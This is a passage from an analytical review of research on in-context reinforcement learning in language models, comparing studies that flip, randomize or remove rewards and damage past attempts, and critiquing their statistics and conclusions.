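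Tests with images and sound also show that the effect varies. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that 16 examples greatly raised the probability of the correct answer for images that contradict what the models learned in training, while answers for ordinary images hardly changed. The models included Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-4-31B. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports that shuffling the labels made models that take audio worse at transcribing speech but left their emotion recognition about the same. The models kept using the right answer format in both tasks.

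None of these experiments flips text labels for a reasoning model, one that writes out a long chain of thought before answering. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) comes closest, but its examples are worked solutions instead of labels. It reports that reasoning models cope better than other models of similar size with solutions that suit them poorly. A reasoning model could plausibly notice that every label is reversed and state the rule explicitly. It might then apply the rule, or decide that the labels are a mistake and ignore them.

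### From labels to rewards

Random rewards correspond closely to random labels, flipped rewards to flipped labels, and the trajectory-only condition to examples without labels. The label studies also show how much an average or a steady accuracy can hide. Researchers can combine the two methods by rewarding choices among meaningless class names.

An important limit of the analogy, however, is that a label gives the right output, while a reward only grades an output the model chose. In Banking77, which has 77 intents, the model might learn from a label that the answer is "card arrival". It would learn from a reward of 0 for "cash withdrawal charge" only that the answer is one of the other 76. If all the intents are equally likely and the model guesses at random, the label provides log₂ 77 ≈ 6.3 bits of information and the reward about 0.1 bits. The model also learns nothing directly about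 answers it never tries.

Flipping rewards also differs from flipping labels when there are more than two possible answers. With only two, a reward of 0 for "positive" implies "negative", so flipping the reward is equivalent to flipping the label. With 77, a consistent relabelling gives the model a new rule to learn, in which each intent has a new name. A flipped reward gives 0 to the right answer and 1 to each of the 76 wrong ones, so it shows which answer to avoid but not which one to give instead.

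Labels are also easier for a language model to use, because following them means continuing the pattern in the prompt. After several positive reviews labelled "negative", the natural continuation for another positive review is "negative". Following a reward can mean breaking the pattern. If the context contains five programs that each scored 0.1, the natural continuation is a sixth program like them, but the low scores are a reason to try something different. A model could therefore follow flipped labels well and still make little use of rewards.

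## When does a wrong reward stop the improvement?

The main evidence that language models learn from rewards in context comes from two studies. Monea and colleagues took classification tasks like those in the label studies and replaced the labels with feedback on whether the model's own guesses were correct. The models stopped learning when this feedback was inverted. Song and colleagues gave models numerical scores for repeated attempts at a single problem, and performance dropped when they set the scores to zero or left them out. The first result is stronger evidence than the second, though neither shows how much weight a model gives to a reward.

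### Learning class names from "correct" and "wrong"

Monea and colleagues used five datasets with between 6 and 150 classes. Besides Banking77, they include CLINC150, which has 150 kinds of request to a virtual assistant, a set of commands to a home assistant, and two versions of TREC, which sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. Each question is a complete task with one action, and the next question is a new one. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem. An episode runs as follows:

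1. A program selects some past episodes and puts them in the prompt, followed by a new question.
2. The model names a class.
3. The program compares the answer with the true class and writes a sentence stating whether it was correct or wrong.
4. The question, the answer and the verdict go into the memory.

The published code runs this loop for 10,000 questions, or 5,000 on the TREC tasks. After every 500 questions it measures accuracy on 500 test questions. The three versions of the method differ mainly in the first step:

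| Procedure | Past episodes that may be shown | How many are shown | Sampling temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | All | As many as fit | 1.0 |
| Naive+ | Only those with a correct answer | As many as fit | 2.0 |
| Stochastic | Only those with a correct answer | Each with probability 0.1, redrawn for every question | 1.0 |

Temperature controls how random the model's choices are. When a model chooses between two classes, a probability of 90% at temperature 1.0 falls to 75% at temperature 2.0. Naive+ differs from Naive in both the filter and the extra randomness, so either could cause a gap between the two methods.

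The Stochastic procedure draws a new random subset of episodes for each question, which can keep a model from continuing to overuse one class. Under Naive, the prompt barely changes from one question to the next, so it still contains the episodes that led to the overuse.

The largest reported gain came from the Stochastic procedure, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Banking77 from 6.2% to 72.2%. At 6.2% accuracy, the model answers about 31 of the first 500 questions correctly, and a typical prompt includes a tenth of those, or about three. Correct answers accumulate faster as accuracy rises. After 5,000 correct answers, a typical prompt would include about 500 of them. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, the smallest showed limited ability to learn this way and the larger ones did best.

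This gain alone is weak evidence that the model understands rewards. Every episode in the prompt is marked "correct", so the verdicts can't help the model choose between episodes. The prompt is in effect an ordinary in-context learning prompt with true labels. Unlike in the label studies, the model had to find the labels by guessing, and a program used the reward to decide which guesses to keep.

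### Inverting the verdicts

To find out what the verdicts themselves contribute, one has to show the model failures as well as successes. Monea and colleagues compared several versions of the feedback:

| Feedback | Episodes in memory | Verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | Correct answers | "Correct" |
| Positive and negative | All answers | True |
| None | All answers | None |
| Inverted | All answers | "Correct" for wrong answers, "wrong" for correct ones |

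The inverted condition keeps both successful and failed episodes in memory, and the code has separate switches for inverting the feedback, omitting it and filtering the memory. Inverting the feedback therefore changes what the model reads about an episode, but not whether the episode stays in memory.

Models that saw random subsets of their past episodes, including both successes and failures, learned when the rewards were correct, though less well than when they saw only successes. They did not learn when the rewards were inverted. This is good evidence that the models used the rewards, since neither imitating the episodes nor getting a clearer idea of the task from them would explain the difference.

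This result is easier to interpret than most because of the task. Without the names of the 77 classes, a model that starts at 6.2% on Banking77 can't identify which of its past answers were right. It has no basis for discounting a wrong reward, so even a small weight on the reward should be enough to mislead it.

It is less clear that inverting the verdicts tests reinforcement learning in particular. At 6.2% accuracy, about 94% of the model's guesses are wrong, and inversion marks them as correct. The result is very close to a prompt full of false labels, and the labels are scattered over dozens of wrong classes, so they don't follow any rule the model could learn. A model that used rewards only to tell which pairs of questions and classes were good examples would fail in the same way.

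The size of the effect is also hard to interpret because each condition builds its own memory. Over 10,000 questions, a slight tendency to reuse classes marked "correct" could compound into a very large gap between conditions. Comparing whole runs shows that the verdicts matter, and in which direction, but not how strongly they affect any single answer.

Monea and colleagues also tried inverting 10% of the verdicts. Such noise does the most damage when successes are rare, so the test becomes much less severe as the model learns. At 6.2% accuracy, about 63% of the answers marked "correct" would be wrong, but at 72.2% accuracy only about 4% would be.

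### Class names without meaning

A model can often guess a class such as "card arrival" from the customer's question, especially once it has seen what the answers look like. To remove this help, Monea and colleagues also ran their tasks with meaningless class names. On CLINC150, Meta's open model Llama started at 0.8% accuracy, close to the 0.67% expected from random guessing among 150 classes, and reached 27.6%. If the classes are equally common, it must have learned which kind of request goes with each of at least about 41 names.

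The model learns slowly at first. At 0.8% accuracy, it gets about eight of every 1,000 questions right, and each correct answer reveals the name of one class. It has to learn these names from the feedback, because it can't get them from its training or work them out by rereading its own guesses.

As expected, there was no gain when the experimenters removed the rewards. This rules out both the domain effect and copying past answers regardless of their quality as explanations for the gain. The results with ordinary class names could not rule out either explanation as clearly.

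However, removing the rewards also makes filtering impossible. Without rewards, more than 99% of the pairings in memory are wrong at the start, so a model that only imitates has almost nothing useful to copy, whereas with rewards and a filter all the pairings are right. The contrast would look the same whether the model used the rewards itself or only copied examples that a program had filtered by reward. Showing the model every episode, with meaningless class names and either true or inverted rewards, would distinguish the two.

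### Why failures helped so little

The models learned less well from successes and failures together than from successes alone, even though the failures gave them more information. Monea and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation in the models' "implicit reasoning about errors". Song and colleagues interpret the results similarly, saying that models do poorly on these tasks unless a prompt encourages exploration or a filter removes the wrong answers.

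Some of this is due to how few of the answers are correct. Llama can fit 74 Banking77 examples into 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models process). At a success rate of 6.2%, about five of those examples would have correct answers and 69 would have wrong ones. Even an ideal learner would gain little from each wrong answer, and a learner with a slight tendency to repeat what it saw could easily lose more from the 69 errors than it gained.

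This finding bears directly on the claim that the models do reinforcement learning, because an RL algorithm should make a failed action less likely. These experiments mostly show that success makes an action more likely, which also happens in supervised learning from good examples. Since the models learned to some extent from mixed verdicts, they could at least discount many of the failures, but that is a weaker ability than learning from them. Even their discounting was imperfect, since they did worse with the failures present than with the failures filtered out.

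### Repeated attempts at one problem

Song and colleagues kept failed attempts in the context because, they argue, learning from failure is a defining feature of RL. They also designed their method so that the model, rather than an outside program, had to do the learning. The program does not select or reorder past attempts by reward, or add a written summary of what went wrong.

The "Preset" version alternates between instructions that ask for something completely different (exploration) and instructions that ask for a higher reward (exploitation). In the "Autonomous" version, every instruction offers both options and the model picks one. Preset achieved the 90% success rate on the Game of 24, and Autonomous reached 84%. Two methods in which the model wrote comments on its own attempts reached 47% and 44%, slightly below the 49% for independent sampling.

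The rewards in this game are unusual. They come from GPT-4.1 itself, which receives a separate prompt asking whether it is still possible to reach 24 after each step. It gives 3 points if it is sure, 1 if success is likely and 0 if it is impossible. One recorded attempt at the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 looks like this:

| Step | Numbers left | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | 3 |
| 19 − 13 = 6 | 4, 6 | 3 |
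| 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 | 0 |

The first two steps were fine, because they left 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. The model then added the two numbers instead of multiplying them. A reader who trusted the rewards would keep the first two steps and change the third, which solves the problem. Rewards for separate steps are therefore far more useful than a single score for the whole attempt. They are also redundant in principle, because a model that can write "3" beside the pair 4 and 6 could make the same judgement when it rereads the attempt.

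The gains extended to creative writing and ScienceWorld. In the writing task, the model had to write four paragraphs that ended with four unrelated sentences, and GPT-4.1 scored each text for coherence. An automatic judge preferred the text from the 50th ICRL round to the highest-scoring of 50 independent texts in 94% of comparisons, after a correction for length. In ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini's best score averaged 88 out of 100 with Preset, compared with 75 for the best of repeated independent attempts.

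The advantage was smaller for a model that already reasons at length. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, Song and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode solved 67% unaided, 80% with ICRL and 83% when it criticized and revised its own answers. In its ordinary mode, it solved 23%, 47% and 43%, respectively.

These comparisons show that a history of attempts and rewards helps, but identifying which part helps requires looking at the versions with part of the history removed.

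### Removing the scores

Song and colleagues tried five changes to their method:

| Change | Rewards shown | Instruction | Attempts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero rewards | All 0 | Unchanged | All |
| Exploration only | None | Be completely different | All |
| Exploitation only | True | Aim for a higher reward | All |
| No instruction | True | None | All |
| Short context | True | Unchanged | Last three |

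The exploitation-only version did about as well as the full method, while the exploration-only version did significantly worse. Performance also fell with the short context and when the reward was absent. Song and colleagues call their evidence a "duck test": the model's behaviour looks like RL in several respects, so it probably is RL. But many of those respects also fit imitation. A model that treats old attempts as drafts should improve as they accumulate and get worse when it can see only three of them, regardless of how it uses the scores, so only the changes to the reward can distinguish RL from imitation.

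The Exploration only variant also drops the instruction to seek higher rewards, and results from the full method suggest that this instruction matters a lot. Preset's success rate rises and falls as the two instructions alternate, even though rewards are present throughout.

In the Game of 24, the exploration instruction also works poorly over many attempts, because it asks for a response that differs from every past attempt in every step. Four numbers allow at most 36 different first steps, because each of the six pairs has a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. A model that obeyed the instruction would run out of first steps before finishing its 50 attempts. It would also have to abandon a good first step after a single bad second step. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, it could never return to 9 + 10 after the failed attempt above. Such a model would do badly even if rewards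 were useless.

Song and colleagues used the exploration-only condition to answer a narrower objection, that their method only generates many different responses and keeps the best. They plotted the best result so far, which tends to favour varied attempts, and exploration only still did worse than their method. This is reasonable evidence against the objection. Giving an exploitation instruction with the rewards deleted would have been a better test of what the rewards contribute, but none of the five changes does this.

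The zero-reward condition comes closer, because it keeps the instructions and the attempts. But in the Game of 24, setting every reward to zero marks even good steps as dead ends. If performance drops, the zeros probably affected the model. That wouldn't show that true rewards were guiding it towards better attempts, because marking good steps as dead ends could lower performance even if true rewards didn't improve it.

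Something similar applies in ScienceWorld, where the true rewards mark progress. In one example, the task is to change the state of water, and the model earns 66 of the 100 points for focusing on the water in the toilet. When every reward is set to zero, that step gets the same score as an invalid command. The record still contains the game's replies, such as "No known action matches that input", and a note on whether the attempt succeeded. The model therefore still gets feedback in words, so the effect of zeroing the rewards may understate how much it depends on feedback in general.

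None of the five changes flips or randomizes the rewards. Song and colleagues did randomize rewards when they studied the model's internal attention to them, but they did not measure the effect on performance. So their experiments can't show whether the scores have to be correct or whether any plausible mixture of high and low numbers would work. Kwon and colleagues tested both flipped and randomized rewards and found little effect.

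### Abstracts the model had never seen

Song and colleagues ran another experiment because, on familiar tasks, repeated attempts might only help a model find a good answer it had already learned in training. They chose 30 scientific papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended, gave the model each paper's title, and asked it to write the abstract. They used ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version, both as the reward and to measure the result.

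In principle, a model could work out the words of an unseen text from the score alone, by trying one word at a time and keeping only those that raise the score. Suppose the real abstract has 100 words and the score is the fraction of them that the model has matched. If the model adds "Bayesian" and the score rises from 0.44 to 0.45, the word is probably in the abstract, and if the score doesn't change, it probably isn't.

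| Method | ROUGE-recall |
|---|---|
| Best of 1,024 independent attempts | 0.44 |
| Model criticizes and revises its own drafts (Self-Refine) | 0.45 |
| Model writes reflections on its drafts (Reflexion) | 0.46 |
| ICRL, 200 rounds | 0.59 |

ICRL did much better than independent attempts with five times as many tries, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. Because the model also can't have remembered the abstracts, Song and colleagues conclude that it learned from the reward.

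They may be right, but recall could also rise for another reason. It does not penalize extra words, so an abstract that is twice as long will usually match more of the original, even if half of it is irrelevant. A model that kept merging its earlier drafts into longer ones, or adding more of the field's vocabulary, would raise its recall over many rounds without using the scores. If the original abstract has 150 words, a draft has to match about 66 of them to score 0.44 and 89 to score 0.59, and many of the additional 23 could be words like "results", "method" and "which".

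The model might also have noticed that longer abstracts earned higher rewards and lengthened them for that reason. That would still be learning from reward, though it is less interesting than discovering what the paper said. To tell these explanations apart, one would need the lengths of the abstracts or a score that also counts the irrelevant words and, above all, a run of 200 rounds with random scores. The experiment makes the strongest case in the study that the history supplied something new, but the reported comparisons are all with other methods of improving a draft, and there is no condition in which only the reward is false.

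## When does a wrong reward leave the improvement intact?

In October 2026, Kwon and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST reported the comparison missing from Song's experiments. They had a model attempt one task repeatedly and falsified only the scores in its prompt. The model still improved. On two sets of programming problems and in ScienceWorld, it did about as well with flipped, random or missing rewards as with true ones. This is good evidence that past attempts can help a model without correct scores, but much weaker evidence that the scores have no effect, because most of the tests could have missed a moderate one.

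### Repeated attempts with false scores

The programming problems come from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections of short Python exercises with unit tests. Kwon and colleagues tested Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, on 40 randomly picked tasks from each collection and 40 tasks from ScienceWorld. Each task began with an empty memory, and each episode added one attempt and its score. Programming tasks ran for 50 episodes and ScienceWorld tasks for 10. A programming prompt had room for only 10 past attempts, so once the memory held more than 10, a program picked 10 at random. The team ran every condition three times with different random seeds.

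With true rewards, the model did clearly better than with no memory on all three benchmarks. With flipped rewards, it also stayed well above the no-memory level, and its scores were closer to those with true rewards, though slightly lower on the programming problems. Scores with random rewards differed from those with true rewards by no more than the variation between seeds, and scores in the trajectory-only condition were similar. The team repeated the ScienceWorld experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and again could not distinguish the differences among true, flipped and random rewards from variation between seeds.

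This result is more impressive because the memory accumulates. As in the experiments by Monea and colleagues, even a slight reliance on false scores could have compounded from round to round, yet the average gap was still small after 50 rounds. Either the model gave the scores very little weight, or something kept correcting it, most likely its own ability to tell a good program from a bad one.

The instructions may also have played a part. The ScienceWorld prompt included instructions to imitate attempts with high scores and avoid repeating those with low ones, so the purpose of the scores was clear. The programming prompt was less explicit. It included a request for code and an explanation that the earlier attempts appeared with their test success rates, but no instruction to aim for a higher score. Both prompts left little room for reasoning, since the model had to reply with a single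 action of at most 32 tokens in ScienceWorld and with only code on the programming problems. Comparing ten scores is harder without a chain of thought, so these curves mainly describe models that answer immediately.

### What the statistics can rule out

For each task, Kwon and colleagues averaged the final-episode scores over the three seeds and then compared conditions across the 40 tasks:

| Benchmark | True rewards compared with | Average difference | 95% confidence interval | p |
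|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Random | +0.005 | −0.064 to 0.075 | 0.88 |
| HumanEval+ | None | +0.037 | −0.056 to 0.130 | 0.42 |
| MBPP+ | Random | +0.028 | −0.042 to 0.098 | 0.43 |
| MBPP+ | None | +0.014 | −0.064 to 0.091 | 0.72 |
| ScienceWorld | Random | −0.76 | −9.40 to 7.86 | 0.86 |
| ScienceWorld | None | +1.96 | −6.73 to 10.64 | 0.65 |

The programming scores are pass rates between 0 and 1, and the final ScienceWorld scores span roughly 80 points. Pairing by task was the right choice because pairing by seed would have averaged away the differences between tasks and made the intervals far too narrow. A second test, which uses only the ranks of the differences, led to the same conclusions.

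All six intervals include zero, and every average difference is below 4% of the benchmark's range. But an effect of reward should be judged against the improvement it might explain, which is much smaller than the full range. Kwon and colleagues write that even the upper end of each interval is a small fraction of the model's gain over having no memory. Their table of tests omits that gain, and another of their results makes the statement doubtful for MBPP+. When they gave the same model ten attempts from the end of a full run, its average pass rate was 0.245. If the run's final episodes went about as well, the gain was at most 0.245, since a pass rate can't be negative. The upper end of the interval for random rewards, 0.098, is 40% of that. A model with no memory presumably solves some of the problems, which would make the gain smaller and the share larger. This is only a rough check, because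 the two experiments may have used different tasks.

The same uncertainty applies to the effect ratio from the label studies. Suppose the memory raised the MBPP+ pass rate by 0.15. Correct scores would then account for 0.028 of that increase, or about 19%, but the interval would run from below zero to about 65%. To narrow the interval around 0.028 from ±0.07 to ±0.02, the team would need about 490 tasks, assuming the differences between tasks stayed as variable.

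The table also omits the most important comparison, between true and flipped rewards. If performance changes in proportion to how well the displayed scores match the true ones, flipping the rewards should do about twice as much damage as randomizing them, so its effect should be easier to detect. Kwon and colleagues noticed a gap between the true-reward and flipped-reward curves on both programming benchmarks. They take it as a sign that the model uses the reward, which fits their separate finding that scores slightly shift which attempts it copies. Without an interval, it is hard to say whether the gap is real or how large it might be.

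A minor result in the appendix suggests that many of the tasks could show little about the effect of reward. The team ran a separate test within each of the 240 tasks, and only one reached p < 0.05. They attributed it to noise, which seems right. But 240 well-calibrated tests should produce about 12 such results by chance even if reward has no effect. Getting only one probably means that many tasks produced nearly the same score in every run, as happens when a model always solves a problem or never does.

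### The same five attempts with different scores

Kwon and colleagues also ran a fixed-memory test, with the same five attempts in every condition. They used 30 tasks from each programming benchmark and six models, which makes 360 pairs of a task and a model. For each condition they averaged five new programs per seed, or 15 programs in total. They then sorted the pairs into three groups:

- "no improvement", if true rewards scored below no memory
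- "reward-agnostic", if true rewards beat no memory but did not beat both random and flipped rewards
- "reward-sensitive", if true rewards beat all three

Adding the two benchmarks together gives these counts for each model:

| Model | No improvement | Reward-agnostic | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B-Instruct | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41 | 17 | 2 |
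| GPT-5-nano | 23 | 35 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21 | 37 | 2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 28 | 28 | 4 |
| Total | 213 | 133 | 14 |

Kwon and colleagues emphasize that only 14 of the 360 pairs, or 3.9%, were reward-sensitive. That percentage understates the effect of reward because it includes 213 pairs in which the memory did not help, so there was no improvement for the scores to cause. The 14 reward-sensitive pairs make up 9.5% of the 147 that did improve.

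Even 9.5%, or 14 of the 147 pairs, is far less than one would expect from a model that ignores reward completely. If the scores had no effect and there were no ties, true rewards would beat both random and flipped rewards by luck in a third of the pairs, or about 49. Counting only pairs where true rewards beat no memory should, if anything, raise that share, because it selects cases where the true-reward condition got lucky. Taken at face value, the low share would mean that true rewards were harmful, which nothing in the learning curves supports.

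Ties are a better explanation. A tie between true rewards and either false condition counts as reward-agnostic, and ties should be common when models write short programs that often pass every test or none. If the scores made no difference, the 14 first places for true rewards would imply about 42 pairs without ties and 105 with them. If true rewards instead came first in every pair without a tie, there would be 14 such pairs and 133 with ties. The published counts are consistent with both cases and anything in between, so a count of the ties would narrow the range a great deal.

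The rule for sorting the pairs also treats very different outcomes alike. Here are three invented pairs:

| No memory | True | Random | Flipped | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Reward-agnostic |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Reward-agnostic |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | Reward-sensitive |

The first pair supports the claim that wrong rewards leave the improvement intact, since the model reached a perfect score regardless of the reward, but it can't show whether the rewards would have mattered on a harder task. In the second pair, the model clearly followed its reward, but the pair counts as reward-agnostic because the model happened to do as well with random rewards as with true ones. The third pair is almost certainly noise. Reporting the average difference in performance between true and flipped rewards among the pairs that improved would have avoided all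 of these problems.

A more basic problem with the fixed-memory test is that it barely reproduces the improvement it is meant to explain. Qwen-3.5-9B gained clearly from its memory in the 50-episode runs, but with five fixed attempts it beat the no-memory condition on only 19 of 60 tasks. It would have done so on about 30 if the memory had made no difference and there were no ties. (The definitions don't cover an exact tie with no memory, but every task is in some group, so those ties are presumably among the 213.) The two smaller open models improved on 10 tasks each. The GPT-5 models, which reasoned before answering, improved on well over half, so they provide a better test. They had only 4 reward-sensitive pairs out of 76 improvements, but they are also the most likely to have reached perfect scores under every condition.

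Kwon and colleagues applied the same three groups to the accumulating-memory runs. On MBPP+, half of the improvements were reward-sensitive, compared with one in eight for the same model with fixed memory. A small effect of reward that grows over many rounds would produce this pattern, but so would chance, given how few tasks there are. A third is a fairer baseline than zero for the share of improvements that would come out reward-sensitive if the reward were useless. At that rate, if 20 of the 40 tasks improved, 10 or more would come out reward-sensitive about 9% of the time. The team interprets the result as showing that most improvement occurs independently of reward even at the level of single tasks, but "most" is not accurate for MBPP+.

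### Damaged attempts

If the scores contribute little, the attempts must contribute most of the gain. To find out what makes an attempt useful, Kwon and colleagues filled the memory of Qwen-3.5-9B with ten attempts of various kinds. The table gives the average result and its standard deviation over five samples:

| What the memory holds | MBPP+ | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts made with no memory | 0.250 ± 0.021 | −32.5 ± 4.5 |
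| Attempts from a full ICRL run | 0.245 ± 0.032 | −42.2 ± 2.9 |
| The same, with the middle parts shuffled | 0.243 ± 0.023 | −38.6 ± 6.1 |
| The same, with pieces of two attempts alternating | 0.251 ± 0.025 | −39.7 ± 5.9 |
| The same, with a random token that breaks the syntax | 0.242 ± 0.021 | – |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 ± 0.017 | −43.0 ± 4.1 |
| Random valid actions, or random pieces of code | 0.102 ± 0.012 | −68.2 ± 3.9 |

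The ScienceWorld averages are negative because a disastrous mistake can bring a penalty of −100, on a scale that otherwise runs from 0 to 100. If −100 is the lowest possible score, an average of −42 means that at least 42% of the episodes ended in such a mistake. The averages therefore depend at least as much on how often the model ruined an episode as on how far it got in the others.

Damaging the attempts made no clear difference on either benchmark. On MBPP+, replacing them with attempts at another task halved the pass rate, and random code did slightly more harm. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the memory has to contain real attempts at the right task, but that the model relies on their "surface form" rather than their meaning.

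The first half of this conclusion is well supported on MBPP+. It also agrees with *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), which studies agents that look up records of earlier tasks and finds that missing or poorly matched records can make the agents worse at new tasks. The evidence from ScienceWorld is less clear. Attempts at a different task scored −43.0, close to the −42.2 for genuine attempts from a full run. They look harmful only when compared with attempts made with no memory, which scored −32.5. The team points out that ScienceWorld tasks share many of their actions, so a record of one task can help with another. That is plausible, but it means relevance to the task is not essential everywhere.

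The claim about surface form goes too far, because the damage was mostly superficial. In the team's example of a shuffled ScienceWorld attempt, the goal is to put a potato in a red box. Only the three middle steps change places. The attempt still begins by focusing on the potato and ends by moving it to the box. Their example of alternating pieces comes from two programs that compute Bell numbers, which count the ways of dividing a set into groups. The combined program doesn't run, since it uses a variable before defining it. But it still contains the check for negative inputs, the answer for zero, the triangle of numbers that both programs build, and the rule for filling in each row. Anyone who could write the function at all could repair it from this. (The description of this test says that it mixes attempts at different tasks, but the example mixes two solutions to the same one. If the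 others did too, the memory was as relevant as before.)

A single misplaced token is even easier to repair. These tests show that a model can use an incorrect draft, as one would expect, but they don't show that it ignores the draft's content. Kwon and colleagues suggest that in ScienceWorld the model benefits from recognizing the correct action wherever it appears in the sequence, which would mean that the model does use the content.

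Another of their experiments supports this. The model did better when a program showed it the highest-scoring attempts than when it showed the lowest-scoring ones. Good and bad attempts look much alike on the surface, so the quality of the content must matter to some extent. The model did somewhat worse with randomly chosen attempts than with the best ones, but the difference was within the variation between seeds.

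The table of damaged attempts would be easier to interpret with a row for no memory. If Qwen-3.5-9B scored 0.12 on these MBPP+ tasks without memory, then attempts at the right task doubled its pass rate, attempts at another task had no effect, and damaging the attempts did not reduce the benefit. If it scored 0.25, none of the memories helped, and attempts at another task did serious harm by distracting the model. In that case, the table would not show what drives improvement. The learning curves make this less likely, but it can't be dismissed, because the fixed-memory test gave weak results.

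Attempts made with no memory were at least as useful as attempts from a full run, and about ten points more useful in ScienceWorld. If the model got steadily better during a run by building on its best work, its later attempts should have been more useful. Kwon and colleagues see this result as evidence against reinforcement learning. It would also fit a benefit that comes from the first few attempts and then levels off, as expected if the attempts mainly made the task clearer.

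### When the order of the steps does matter

Other research found that damaged records can greatly reduce an agent's performance. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store records of past tasks and retrieve them for new ones. They emptied the records, shuffled their steps or swapped in unrelated ones. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, shuffling the records that a team of GPT-5.2 agents had built up cut its success rate on 134 tasks from 75.4% to 47.0%. With another model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, replacing a set of prepared example records with irrelevant ones cut success from 78.4% to 47.8%.

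The same kinds of damage hardly mattered on some other tasks. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Shuffling changed its score from 62 to 63 on one set and from 48 to 46 on the other, and unrelated records had just as little effect. The team thinks the records had little to add because the model already knew enough to answer, a problem that also limits reward tests on easy tasks.

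These experiments contradict any general claim that models use only the surface form of past attempts. They don't contradict the finding that false rewards do little harm, because they didn't change the rewards. The results may differ because the records come from different sources. Zhao and colleagues retrieved records of similar tasks with different objects and places, so the useful part is the procedure, such as finding a cup before washing it and washing it before putting it away. Shuffling destroys that procedure. In the experiments by Kwon and colleagues, the attempts are at the same task, so a model can still learn from a scrambled one which objects and actions are worth trying. Their shuffle also changed less, since it kept the first and last steps in place. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

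### How far the result extends

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only direct ICRL and did not test models trained specifically to learn from rewards in context. They also note that their open models have 4 to 9 billion weights, their commercial models are mid-range, and none of the models they tested is known to be larger than 100 billion. Model size could matter a lot, because the effect of random labels grew when researchers tested larger models and longer prompts. The same may be true of rewards, since swapping the scores changed GPT-6 Astra's choices in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

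The team also reports results only for standard prompts, and says that other wordings might make models respond more to reward. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that the improvement curve hardly changes even when instructions tell the model to explore, exploit or reason about the rewards. Except for the ScienceWorld prompt, which asks the model to imitate high-scoring attempts, the paper tests such instructions by measuring how often the model copies its memory, not how well it performs. The performance curves don't include the alternating instructions that Song and colleagues relied on. The abstract also mentions four benchmarks, while the body describes three.

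It is also unclear how much the answer depends on the model. Qwen-3.5-9B produced all the main curves and all the results on damaged attempts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes an ordinary RL experiment in which two versions of OLMo-2 trained on exactly the same attempts and random rewards, yet one gained more than the other. The difference must have come from what each version could already do. If the same holds in context, a model's improvement under random rewards reveals at least as much about the model as about the reward, and a result from one 9-billion-weight model is weak evidence for a claim about language models in general. No reply to the study or independent replication of it seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

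## Does the model read the reward, and as a number or as words?

Average task scores can miss a small response to reward, so Kwon and colleagues also measured how the score beside an attempt changes the chance that the model writes that attempt again. True scores made the model repeat its best attempt more often and its worst attempt less often, as reinforcement learning predicts, though the shifts were small. It is less clear whether models respond to the number itself or to what it means.

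### Two measures of copying

For each programming task, the team filled the memory with ten attempts that Qwen-3.5-9B had written without any memory. They then followed the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring attempts.

Their first measure is the leave-one-out difference. It compares the log probability of an attempt when that attempt is in the memory with its log probability when only the other nine are there:

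ΔLOO(τ\*) = log π(τ\* | q, m, M) − log π(τ\* | q, m, M \ {τ\*})

Here τ\* is the attempt, q the task, m the instructions and M the memory, and M \ {τ\*} is the memory without that attempt. The team averages the log probabilities over the tokens of the program, so a difference of 0.416 means that each token becomes about 1.5 times as probable on average, since e^0.416 ≈ 1.5. Over a program of 100 tokens, even a difference of 0.1 per token makes the exact program about 22,000 times as probable, but the model may still almost never write it if it was improbable enough to begin with.

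The second measure is the replay rate, which is how often the model reproduces an earlier attempt. The team sampled 500 programs per condition and compared their syntax trees, which represent the code's structure but not its layout. The target replay rate is the share of new programs that match the attempt being followed, and the memory replay rate is the share that match any of the ten earlier attempts.

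With no memory of the ten attempts, the model still matched one of them in 16.3% of its new programs. When it saw the attempts without scores, the share rose to 34.3%.

### Small shifts in the right direction

| Condition | ΔLOO, worst attempt | ΔLOO, best attempt | Replay, worst attempt | Replay, best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | – | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without scores | 0.416 | 0.162 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
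| True scores | 0.360 | 0.173 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Score of that attempt flipped | 0.474 | 0.145 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Adding true scores lowered both measures for the worst attempt and raised both for the best. Flipping the score of the attempt in question reversed all four changes. A model that could not read the scores, or ignored them completely, would have no reason to produce this pattern. (The replay rates in the last row come from the main text. The appendix gives 3.6% and 2.4% for the same condition, which changes the sizes of the shifts but not their directions.)

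However, the worst attempt still has a positive leave-one-out difference when its low score is visible. The model was more likely to write the program when the failed attempt was in its context, and the low score only reduced the increase. A policy-gradient update would make a below-average attempt less likely.

Without scores, the worst attempt also gained more from being in the memory than the best one. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that exposure alone does not favor good attempts. The result may also arise because correct solutions to a short exercise often look alike. Removing the best attempt may therefore leave several similar ones among the other nine programs, while a bad program is more likely to be the only one of its kind.

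### How large is the effect?

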